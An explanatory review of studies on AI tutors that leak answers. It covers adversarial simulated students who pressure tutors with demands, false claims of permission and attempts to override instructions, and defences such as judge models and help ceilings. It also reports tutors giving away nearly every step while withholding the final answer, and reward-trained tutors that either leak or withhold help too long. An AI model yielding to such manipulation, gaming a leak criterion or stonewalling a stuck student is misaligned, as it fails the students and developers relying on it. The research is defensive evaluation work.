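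A tutor can also fail by continuing to withhold help from a student who needs more of it. Shao and colleagues measure "over-refusal" separately because a tutor that refused to say anything useful would never leak an answer.

### Why length matters

Suppose a tutor has a 5% chance of leaking the answer on each turn. The chance that it gets through ten turns without leaking is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the student has about a 40% chance of getting the answer at some point. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. The last column uses 16 turns because students in a chemistry course described below sent about that many messages per session.

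| Chance of a leak on each turn | Chance of at least one leak in 10 turns | In 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that turns are independent, but real turns are not. If a tutor leaked on every turn with one student in 20 and never with the others, its leak rate per turn would still be 5%, but the share of sessions with a leak would also be 5%, however long they lasted. If repeated requests make the tutor more likely to leak, that share could grow faster than in the table. Tests of single replies cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to test whole conversations.

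### 240 word problems and a persistent student

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, ran such conversations on 240 school maths word problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. The tutor's prompt contained the correct answer and an instruction to give hints but never reveal it. The main tutors were three open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

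Each conversation stopped as soon as the tutor or the student stated the answer. A program searched every message for the digits of the answer, and a judge model then decided whether each flagged message revealed the answer. The researchers compared the judge with two human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was high, at 0.81 for the tutor's messages and 0.88 for the student's, but it was based on only 30 examples of each kind.

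The simulated students all pressed the tutor for the answer, with tactics ranging from blunt demands to emotional appeals and invented reasons, but some kept up the pressure better than others. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer, averaged over three runs.

| Simulated student | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: has instructions to get the answer | 10% | 4% | 14% |
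| Plans each message before sending it | 18% | 9% | 25% |
| Has other agents check and rewrite its messages | 27% | 13% | 48% |
| Sends messages that a model wrote in advance | 52% | 23% | 65% |
| Sends messages that the researchers wrote in advance | 40% | 46% | 75% |
| Trained to be persistent | 34% | 70% | 82% |

Qwen 32B looks very reliable with the simple student but very unreliable with the trained one, so a leak rate means little unless we know which student the tutor was tested with. The tutors' ranking also changes, since Qwen 32B leaked least with the simple student but twice as often as Llama 8B with the trained one.

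Qwen2.5 72B leaked answers in 80% of conversations with the trained student, more than the smaller 32B version. Leaks were also common outside maths. Qwen 7B gave the trained student 88% of answers to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and philosophy, and 88% of solutions to programming problems.

When the tutor leaked a programming solution, it often did so in stages. It began with guiding questions, then outlined the program, wrote pieces of code and finally merged them into a working solution.

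### What the leak rates leave out

Most conversations with the simple student ended because the student, rather than the tutor, stated the answer. This happened in 64% of conversations with Llama 8B, 75% with Qwen 32B and 61% with Qwen 7B, but in only 2 to 4% with the trained student.

A tutor has fewer chances to leak the answer if the student finishes the problem early, so the low leak rates with the simple student partly reflect short conversations. If we leave out the conversations that the student ended, the rates with the simple student rise to about 28% for Llama 8B, 17% for Qwen 32B and 36% for Qwen 7B. The rates with the trained student are still much higher for the two Qwen models (about 72% and 84%), but only a little higher for Llama 8B (about 35%).

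Zhao and colleagues say that the simple student often solved the problem by following the tutor's hints. That may be true of many conversations, and the student stated the answer more often on easier problems. But in their formal description, the student's prompt also contains the correct solution, so the model may sometimes have repeated it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, lists this among the risks of using simulated students.

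The average number of turns before a leak is also easy to misread, because it covers only the conversations in which the tutor leaked. With the trained student, Qwen 32B leaked in 70% of conversations, after 10.8 turns on average. When it planned each reply first, the average fell to 9.1 turns, but the tutor leaked in only 3% of conversations.

The leak rates count only a stated final answer, so a tutor that gave away every step except the last would pass the test. The researchers left the quality of hints to future work.

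### Two defences and three tutoring models

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of making the tutors more reliable. In the first, the tutor had to write out its reasoning about how to guide the student before replying. In the second, a judge model checked each draft for the answer, and a third agent rewrote any draft that contained it. The table shows leak rates with the trained student.

| Tutor | Prompt only | Reasons before replying | Second agent checks drafts |
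|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |

Both defences worked well for every tutor except Qwen 7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the defences depend on how well the model can reason about its reply or rewrite a draft. The tutors still seem to have been useful with the defences in place, because the simple student reached the answer about as often as before.

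The result for the checking agent may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers say the same judge checked the drafts and scored the finished conversations. A leak that the judge failed to recognise would pass the check and also go uncounted in the results.

Training a model to tutor did not protect it from the persistent student. Zhao and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained for tutoring:

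- TutorRL-7B leaked in 17% of conversations with the simple student and 83% with the trained one. The ordinary Qwen 7B leaked in 14% and 82%.
- MathDial-SFT leaked in 40% and 70%.
- SocraticLM leaked in 34% and 70%. When it leaked to the trained student, it did so after only 2.6 turns on average.

TutorRL-7B withheld the answer longer than Qwen 7B, leaking it to the trained student after 8.7 turns instead of 6.3. Researchers usually train and test tutors on students who want to learn, which may explain why these models did poorly with one who only wanted the answer.

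GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did much better with only the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that it leaked in 4.58% of "responses" to the trained student. That percentage matches 11 out of 240, so it almost certainly refers to whole conversations. If it were the rate per reply, the chance of at least one leak over ten independent turns would be about 37%. With so few leaks, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 8%.

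Some of GPT-5's hints were very revealing. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers did not count this as a leak because it had not stated the answer.

### Losing the instruction over a long conversation

Models can also stop following a rule when nobody is pushing them to break it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. The simulated user asked everyday questions and set rules about style or format, such as avoiding pronouns. A judge model checked each reply against the rules in force.

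Between the first turn and the last, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the user gave one rule at the start, 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and 63% when the user added the rules one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost no more than 12% with a single rule, but it lost 25% with three rules at once and 40% when they came one at a time. By the end, it was following all the rules less than 60% of the time in both of the conditions with several rules.

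The results for several rules are more relevant, because a tutoring prompt such as GPT Tutor's is a list of rules. But *SEQUOR* tested rules from a user about the form of a reply, not rules from a developer about what to withhold. Most tutoring sessions are also much shorter than 50 turns.

Restating the rules seems to help. In Canaverde and colleagues' tests, accuracy returned to its starting level whenever the user replaced an old rule with a new one, though it then often fell faster than before. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns, then complied once a reminder restated the limit. GPT-4.1 followed the rules throughout. A developer could also repeat a tutor's rules during the session, although neither study tested a tutor.

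Forgetting the instruction to withhold answers is probably not the only reason tutors give them away. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a study of brainstorming with chatbots, separates recalling a constraint from obeying it, because a model may repeat a constraint correctly and still break it. Under pressure, the models' adherence fell at first but levelled off after the second turn. If tutors behave similarly, much of the risk would come early in a session, and the calculation that treats turns as independent would overstate the risk in long sessions.

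### Newer models, turn by turn

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) scored each of the tutor's replies separately. A test of whole conversations can miss a tutor that reveals too much on the way to the answer. On every turn, the simulated student did one of nine things chosen at random, such as getting stuck, changing the subject or making a wrong attempt. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked the tutor's reply against whichever of 12 teaching rules applied.

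One rule was not to solve the problem for the student. When a short prompt told the models to guide without revealing the solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this rule 79% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 59% and GPT-5 49%. The judge was correct only 77% of the time on this rule. If it erred equally in both directions, a tutor that never broke the rule would score 77%, so Gemini's score would be about the highest possible on this test.

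GPT-5's 49% and its 11 leaks in 240 conversations are compatible because the two tests counted different things. Zhao and colleagues counted only giving the final answer as a leak, while the judge in *SIT-Eval* could also mark a tutor down for giving away part of the work. A tutor that often did a step for the student but withheld the final answer would get both results, and GPT-5's revealing hints fit this pattern.

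Mussabayev and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that spelled out all 12 rules. It improved the overall scores of four of the five general-purpose models, as expected, since the prompt contained the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 73% to 82%. GPT-5 got worse, mainly because it sent an empty reply on 265 of 650 turns.

*SafeTutors* compared single questions with longer conversations in maths, physics and chemistry. Across 11 models, the rate of "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations. This was the largest rise among the benchmark's 11 categories of harm, and average harm in each subject rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points. The only category with "pedagogical" in its name covers excessive trust in the tutor, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it, so the 77.8% is not a rate of answer leakage. Hazra and colleagues also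 wrote the students' messages to escalate from turn to turn, so the comparison mixes the effects of length and pressure.

Weaker or older models gave solutions away early, even when prompted to teach. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges rated conversations in which chatbots were told to use one of three teaching strategies. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1 mini, gave an immediate solution in 21.3% of cases and a partial one in 32.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer.

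There is little systematic evidence on the tutoring modes that companies offer to the public. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that in dozens of manual conversations, ChatGPT's Study Mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning gave away answers, dealt badly with confused students and often fell back on multiple-choice questions. The researchers call the assessment informal. They could not run a large, repeatable test because none of the modes had an API.

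### Tutors that hold back too long

A tutor can withhold the answer on every turn and still fail the student. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* analysed 1,260 sessions from a general chemistry course at an American university. The tutor, which ran on GPT-4o, helped students plan solutions to eight problems. Its prompt instructed it never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time and to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after a wrong or incomplete answer.

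Students were stuck in about a third of their messages, meaning they made a conceptual error, expressed doubt or asked for help. After the first such message, 39.7% gave a fully correct answer on their next turn. After the sixth in a row, only 18.8% did. The drop is partly because students who got unstuck easily had already moved on, but the tutor's replies seem to have contributed too.

When a prepared question failed, the tutor's prompt called for more specific hints, but in 299 cases the tutor asked another prepared question, and 28.1% of students then recovered. In the 88 cases where it addressed the student's mistake instead, 39.8% recovered. That advantage is uncertain because 88 cases is a small sample and the tutor's replies were not randomly assigned.

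One in five sessions ended early, with fewer than ten student messages and no attempt to carry out a solution. In those sessions, the tutor and student tended to get stuck on which concepts the problem involved. When a student could not name them, the tutor kept asking.

The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.6, reply to students at 150 of the moments when they were stuck. When told only to act as a tutor, it answered directly in 50.7% of cases. When also told to guide the student instead of giving the answer, it never answered directly, not even in part, and asked a question every time. But this instruction also took away hints that a stuck student might have needed. And 150 replies without a direct answer are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% per reply. At that rate, more than a quarter of sessions with 16 independent turns would include at least one direct answer.

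Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, tested a tutor that gives more help each time the learner fails to use what it has offered. It divides a programming task into decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner is stuck on a decision, the tutor does the following:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
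2. It asks again with a more specific hint.
3. It works through a similar, smaller problem and asks the learner to apply the idea.
4. It settles that one decision for the learner and moves on.

As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind of hint. The program that runs the tutor tracks the steps, so the model doesn't have to.

In the trial, 131 adults each did three Python tasks, one with this step-by-step tutor, one with a tutor that only asked questions, and one with an unrestricted assistant. All three systems ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Learners ended up with the full answer in about one in 16 sessions with the step-by-step tutor, one in six with the question-only tutor, and three in five with the unrestricted assistant.

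Hou and colleagues designed both tutors to stop withholding the answer if a learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds, so these figures show how often learners reached that point, not how often the tutors leaked answers. Fewer learners reached it when help increased gradually. Learners also reported less frustration with the step-by-step tutor than with the one that only asked questions.

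### What is known from real classrooms

Nobody seems to have published the share of ordinary classroom sessions in which a guidance-first tutor reveals the solution. The rates above come from simulated students, and *TutorCaseBench* (2026) cites research showing that such students rarely become frustrated or lose interest and accept a tutor's feedback without resistance. A simple simulated student is therefore probably more cooperative than a real one, while Zhao and colleagues' trained student presses for the answer far more than most real students do.

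*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) covers 309 students in a university cybersecurity course who sent 142,526 messages over a semester to a GPT-4o tutor with a Socratic prompt. Only 3.5% of the messages asked for a full solution, but that is an average of about 16 requests per student. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting a solution, a student who made 16 requests would have a more than 50% chance of getting at least one.

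Among conversations with at least four student messages, the researchers distinguished "reactive" ones, in which students mostly pasted in material and waited for an explanation, from "proactive" ones, in which they brought their own attempts or specific questions. Students asked for the solution in a quarter of the reactive conversations and 12% of the proactive ones. The tutor usually refused, and some students asked again.

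The researchers also checked the tutor's final reply in 379 conversations for leaked answers. Nearly half of these replies told the student what to do next, and about a quarter offered other support for working out the problem. The tutor sometimes gave solutions. Because the researchers checked only final replies, even this analysis does not give a leak rate for whole sessions.

Real students often ask what to do next, a request that a leak test would not count. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), this was the second most common kind of message, at 4.4% of student turns, while requests for help with the solution made up 1.6%. A student who gets the next step each time may never need to ask for the answer. The proof-course chatbot at Carnegie Mellon gave away most of a proof in this way.

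The chemistry study came close to measuring how often a tutor gives away answers in a classroom. In the 150 cases where students were stuck, the tutor's original replies included a direct answer 19.3% of the time. But the researchers counted any direct reply to a student's question, which could be a single fact instead of the solution. Their coding scheme included answer leakage, but they did not report those results.

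## Enforcing the rule outside the prompt

Developers can enforce the rule outside the prompt by having software check each reply before the student sees it, or by training the model to withhold answers by default. Both methods reduce answer leakage in tests, but tutors that use them can still give away too much, and some become less helpful.

### Limits built into course assistants

Programming courses were early users of such software. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that 52 students used for 12 weeks in a first-year computing course. Students filled in a form with their programming language, the relevant code, any error message and their question. The software passed each request through a series of prompts and was designed never to return solution code, however the student worded the request.

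A rule against giving code doesn't stop a tutor from describing the solution in words. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (2023), a follow-up, includes a sample reply to a student who has to remove the middle character from a string of odd length. The reply contains no code, but it gives the student the whole method, which is to find the length with the len() function, check whether it is odd, and cut out the middle character by slicing.

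CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course, built an AI assistant in the form of a rubber duck that guides students towards solutions. According to *Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, about 70 students had access to the course's AI tools in summer 2023, followed by thousands online. CS50's rules permit the duck but treat the use of ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools as academic dishonesty unless a course explicitly allows it. This rule covers a gap that checks on a tutor can't, since they can't stop a student from opening another chatbot, but it depends on students' honesty.

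*SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes an assistant at Ashoka University in India that limits what students send. It accepts eight queries a day. Before it replies, the student has to submit an explanation of their current understanding, an attempt or some code, and the software checks that the submission is complete and relevant. At the end of each interaction, it asks the student to write down what they learned. Over three weeks, students' questions became more precise, and about 75% of students consistently wrote substantive reflections, though some tried to get around this step. There was no comparison group, so students might have improved just as much without these limits.

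### An eight-rung ladder of help

Pisan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington Bothell, built a more elaborate system for two data structures courses. It ranks help on a ladder from H0, the least revealing, to H7, the full solution. The right-hand column of the table shows how the ladder, which Pisan wrote for programming, applies to the line problem.

| Rung | What the tutor may do | On the line problem |
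|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "You're on the right track, keep going" |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | The line must be parallel to the given one and pass through (-2, 3) |
| H2 | Point to the relevant concept or slide | See the slide on slopes of parallel lines |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | What is the slope of the given line? |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words | Reuse the slope, then use the point to fix the remaining number |
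| H5 | Work through a different problem | The line through (1, 4) parallel to y = 2x is y = 2x + 2, with every step shown |
| H6 | Give an outline with the key parts blank | 2(__) - 3(__) + c = 0 |
| H7 | Show the full solution | 2x - 3y + 13 = 0 |

On every turn, ordinary code sets a help ceiling, the highest rung the tutor may use in that reply. The code works from the student's record and does not read the student's words, so a claim such as "my TA said it is fine" has no effect on it. The main rules are:

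- The less a student has mastered a topic, the higher the ceiling. If a question involves several topics, the weakest one counts.
- A student who posts code and asks for help gets at least H4.
- During an exam on a topic, the tutor gives almost no help with it.
- An instructor can switch on a mode that allows full solutions, but not during an exam.
- Demanding the solution does not lower the ceiling.

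Giving weaker students more help fits the worked-example research, and H5 lets the tutor solve a similar problem for them.

The ceiling still depends indirectly on the student's message, because a small model classifies the message by topic and type of request and detects whether it contains code. A student could therefore raise the ceiling by pasting in some code, or perhaps by mentioning a topic they are weak in. They could not get the full solution this way, because only the instructor can unlock H7.

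### One question about buggy code

Suppose a student with a good record posts a C++ loop that runs one step too far because it uses "<=" where it needs "<", and asks what is wrong. The system handles the message as follows:

1. The small model labels the message as a question that contains code and identifies the topic. Other software looks up related slides and textbook passages.
2. The code sets the ceiling. The student's record alone might give H2, but the posted code raises it to H4, so the tutor may describe an approach in words and may not show any code.
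3. Another small model suggests a teaching move, such as asking the student to predict what happens on the loop's last pass. The move cannot raise the ceiling.
4. The main model drafts a reply. Its prompt contains the ladder, the ceiling for this turn and a description of the instructor's teaching style drawn from several hundred lecture transcripts.
5. A detector, which is also ordinary code, searches the draft for C++. Under a ceiling that allows no code, it removes even a function's first line or a template with blanks. If the draft includes the corrected loop, the detector cuts it out.
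6. A judge model checks the draft, because the turn involves code under a no-code ceiling. It receives the ceiling, the draft and the course material but not the student's message, so the student cannot slip instructions to it. It should reject a draft that says "<=" ought to be "<", which gives away the bug without any code.
7. The main model then rewrites the reply once, with the judge's objection in its prompt. A good rewrite would point to the loop's condition and ask which item the last pass reads. If the detector still finds code, the student gets a prepared pointer instead.

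The detector misses solutions that are written in plain prose or another programming language, or split across several blocks, so the judge has to catch those. Pisan also does not let the main model decide whether a student's program is correct. When the testing feature is on, the system runs the program against tests, and the model can only describe the results.

### Four tests and four runs

Pisan set four acceptance tests for the tutor:

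| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Solution code never reaches the student | No cases |
| The judge doesn't send back honest help | At most 5% of such replies revised, and none blocked |
| Replies stay within the ceiling under pressure | At least 95% |
| Nobody passes an exam through manipulation or a grading failure | No cases |

Software simulated four kinds of student: one who was genuinely stuck, one who kept demanding code, one who falsely claimed to have permission, and one who tried to override the tutor's instructions. A stronger model then judged the replies again. Each run took about two dozen turns and cost less than a dollar.

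| Run | Honest help revised | Replies within the ceiling | Main changes since the run before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% in fact | |
| 2 | 43% | 96% | Auditing model given the course sources; stricter code detector; H4 minimum for posted code |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Tutor cites only material the system has found; H4 minimum covers any message involving code |
| Final | 0% | 100% | Tutor may not name the bug at low rungs; judge accepts general programming facts |

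The 54% compliance rate in the first run was partly a measurement error. The auditing model did not have the course material the tutor had used, so it marked legitimate citations as unsupported. With that corrected, compliance was about 77%.

Needless revision of honest help stayed at 43% in the second run, and Pisan could not tell why until the system recorded the judge's reasons. In two thirds of the cases, the tutor had invented a citation. Its prompt told it to ground every claim about the course in the material, so it cited material even when the search had found nothing relevant. The remaining cases came from messages like "here is my code, what is wrong?", which the small model labelled as questions rather than attempts, so the H4 minimum did not apply. The judge was right to object in these cases, because the tutor's replies broke its rules.

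These percentages are based on very few replies. A rate of 43% is three replies in seven or six in 14, and even if all 14 replies were clean, the true revision rate could be nearly 20%. Pisan also fixed the failures using the same kind of scripted turns he measured them on, so the final scores may overstate how well the tutor would do with unfamiliar students. Models played the students and judged the replies, and nobody measured learning. Pisan plans a controlled trial that would compare the supervised tutor with no tutor and with a version that gives full explanations, using a test two weeks after a unit.

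### What strict checking does to the help

In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested a similar design on many more replies. Code checks each draft for the answer, for numbers and equations that lead to it, and for decisive steps. If a draft fails, the student gets a prepared reply.

Kadir ran 599 replies by Gemini 3.5 through the checks and had three judge models look for leaks. A majority of the judges found leaks in 181 of the unchecked replies and in none after the strictest checks. But those checks replaced 581 of the 599 replies, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. In a looser version, the code checked first, and a model checked only the replies that passed. This version replaced 505 replies and left 14 leaks, while the code alone left 11, so adding the model did not measurably reduce leaks in this test.

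The judges probably missed many leaks. Three people rated 236 replies from a later test, and at least two of them agreed on 48 leaks. The panel of models caught about five of those. A count of zero from such a panel does not mean there were no leaks, and Pisan's 100% depends on a model's rating too. The human raters also found that the checks reduced leaks, from 32 of 117 replies without them to 16 of 119 with them, but all three found the checked replies less helpful.

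A check that passes the cases it was tuned on can also miss new kinds of leaks. Kadir revised the code checks until they made no mistakes on 200 invented cases, then tried them on 200 new cases that hid the answer by encoding it. The code checks caught none of the new leaks, while a model caught 83%.

How well a detector works also depends on the subject. Finished C++ code is easy to recognise, so Pisan's detector can remove it and leave the rest of a reply alone. On the line problem, a leak could be the number 13, the sum 4 + 9 or a sentence that gives away the answer, and the same numbers might appear in a good hint. A detector strict enough to catch all of these will also remove many useful replies.

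### Training on example lessons

In *SocraticLM*, a 2024 conference paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a model of the same name on example lessons. They had GPT-4 write 35,000 conversations about primary-school maths problems by playing three roles. A "teacher" guided a "student" through each problem, and a "dean" checked the teacher's messages and could revise them before the student received them. The student could have one of six profiles, such as poor at calculation or not interested in learning.

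In one conversation, Julie reads 12 pages of a book one day and twice as many the next, and the student guesses that she read 12 pages on the second day. The teacher's draft asked for the result of 12 times 2, which left the student only the arithmetic. The dean replaced this with a question about how many pages she would have read on the second day. The dean did this once, in the training data, while Pisan's judge does much the same job as the student waits.

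The researchers trained ChatGLM3-6b, a small open model, to imitate the teacher. Ten people then compared its replies with GPT-4's without knowing which was which. The trained model scored 0.62, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. But training on these conversations alone cut the model's accuracy on a standard set of maths word problems from 62% to 31%. A further round of training on ordinary problem solving brought it back to 61%. This step was essential because a tutor that can't solve the problem will give wrong hints.

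Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026), in *SocraticRepair*, used the same approach for finding bugs in Python programs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,213 invented conversations. The model first writes a plan of what the student should understand and fix, then tracks which parts the student has demonstrated. A conversation ends only when the student has demonstrated every part and the program passes its tests, so a student who finds a working fix by luck still has to explain it.

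In 159 conversations with simulated students, the trained tutor leaked a solution too early in 12.6% of them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger but older model. The rates per turn were 1.9% and 7.4%. The tutor's conversations averaged eight rounds and GPT-4o's averaged five. If every turn carried the same independent risk, about 14% and 32% of conversations would contain a leak, close to the observed rates. In this test at least, the leak rate per turn predicted the rate per conversation fairly well.

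The tutor made technical errors in 41 of the 52 plans it wrote for new programs, even though it was given the correct program. To compare tutoring quality, Kopytskyi and colleagues gave the tutor plans written by GPT-4o and checked by another model. With those plans, it asked better questions than GPT-4o but made more technical mistakes.

### Training by reward

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own conversations and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. Unlike training a model to imitate good lessons, this tests whether its own hints work. The tutor was Qwen2.5 7B, and the student was another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on 10,000 maths problems, each of which the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time on its own.

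For each problem, the tutor held eight separate conversations with the student. After each conversation, the student tried the problem eight times, and judge models decided whether the tutor had taught properly or given too much away. The reward was:

reward = s + (p - 1) × λ

Here s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and p is 1 if every judge accepted the conversation and 0 if any rejected it. The researchers choose λ, the penalty for a rejected conversation, in advance.

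Suppose a tutor reveals the answer in one conversation, and the student gets all eight attempts right but the judges reject the conversation. In another, the tutor gives only hints, the student gets four attempts right, and the judges accept it. With no penalty for rejection (λ = 0), the rewards are 1 and 0.5, so the model learns to reveal answers. With λ = 0.75, they are 0.25 and 0.5, so it learns to give hints. Once λ is above 1, revealing the answer earns less than an acceptable conversation that taught the student nothing. A high penalty can therefore produce a tutor that never reveals answers but doesn't help students much.

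The table shows results on 500 new problems. The improvement is the share of problems the student solved after the conversation minus the share solved before it.

| Tutor | Student's improvement (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
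| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The trade-off works broadly as intended but isn't perfectly smooth. The model leaked more with λ = 1 (18.4%) than with λ = 0.75. LearnLM almost never leaked but barely helped the student, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it holds back too much.

The improvement scores are also flawed because the student took the test on the same problem with the tutor's messages still in view. A student who had only read the answer therefore counted as having learned. LearnLM may have scored low partly because its students had no answer to copy.

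### Testing the student without the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changes the test to remove this flaw. After the conversation, the software hides the tutor's messages, and the simulated student solves a new version of the problem. Telling the student the answer should therefore not help. The tutor also gets a fixed penalty if it states something false or gives away the solution.

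The new test alone did not stop the tutor from giving answers. Without the fixed penalties, a small, 4-billion-parameter version of the tutor gave the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method. The students improved about equally in both cases. Giving the answer no longer raised the model's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so the model kept doing it. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact gap is uncertain.

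Their largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, leaked answers in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training. Training may have less room to reduce leaks in newer models. It did change how the tutor taught. In simulated lessons based on real ones, requests to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's teaching moves. But the tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether, which makes it poor preparation for an unassisted test. It stopped because each training conversation covered only one problem, and letting the student work alone earned no reward within that conversation.

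Macina and colleagues also retested the 2025 tutor, which gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B did so in 93%, compared with 29% in the 2025 paper. The two tests used different judges, problems and conversation lengths, so leak rates from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model.

### Cost, inspection and over-refusal

Checks add to the cost of every message. Pisan's system can call four models for one reply, and its main prompt is about 160,000 characters long, though the provider stores it between turns. Someone also has to prepare the course, which for this system meant 136 linked learning goals and hundreds of lecture transcripts. Training costs more at the start. One run by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used four graphics processors for about two days and cost roughly $400, and the trained model then needs no extra calls. But the developer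 has to run that model and may have to train again when a better one appears.

A system of checks is easier to inspect than a trained tutor. Pisan's software records the ceiling, the judge's verdict and the rung used on every turn, so a teacher can find out whether a leak came from a wrong ceiling, a missed piece of code or a lenient judge. A developer can then change one rule without affecting the rest. A trained tutor keeps no record of why it gave a hint, so researchers have to test it to find its habits. Macina and colleagues discovered the missing independent work only by classifying the tutor's messages. Training also doesn't guarantee that a tutor will withhold answers under pressure, since earlier tutoring models often leaked them to Zhao and colleagues' persistent student.

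Both checks and training can make a tutor too strict. Overly strict checks reject drafts that offer honest help, and developers can count those rejections, as Pisan did. An overly strict trained tutor keeps asking questions and never gets to the point, which developers will notice only if they also measure whether stuck students get unstuck.

The two approaches can also be combined. A trained model that rarely leaks would have fewer replies rejected, and the checks would catch some of the leaks that remain. But a check helps little if the model rewriting the reply is poor, as Zhao and colleagues found when they added one to their weakest tutor.
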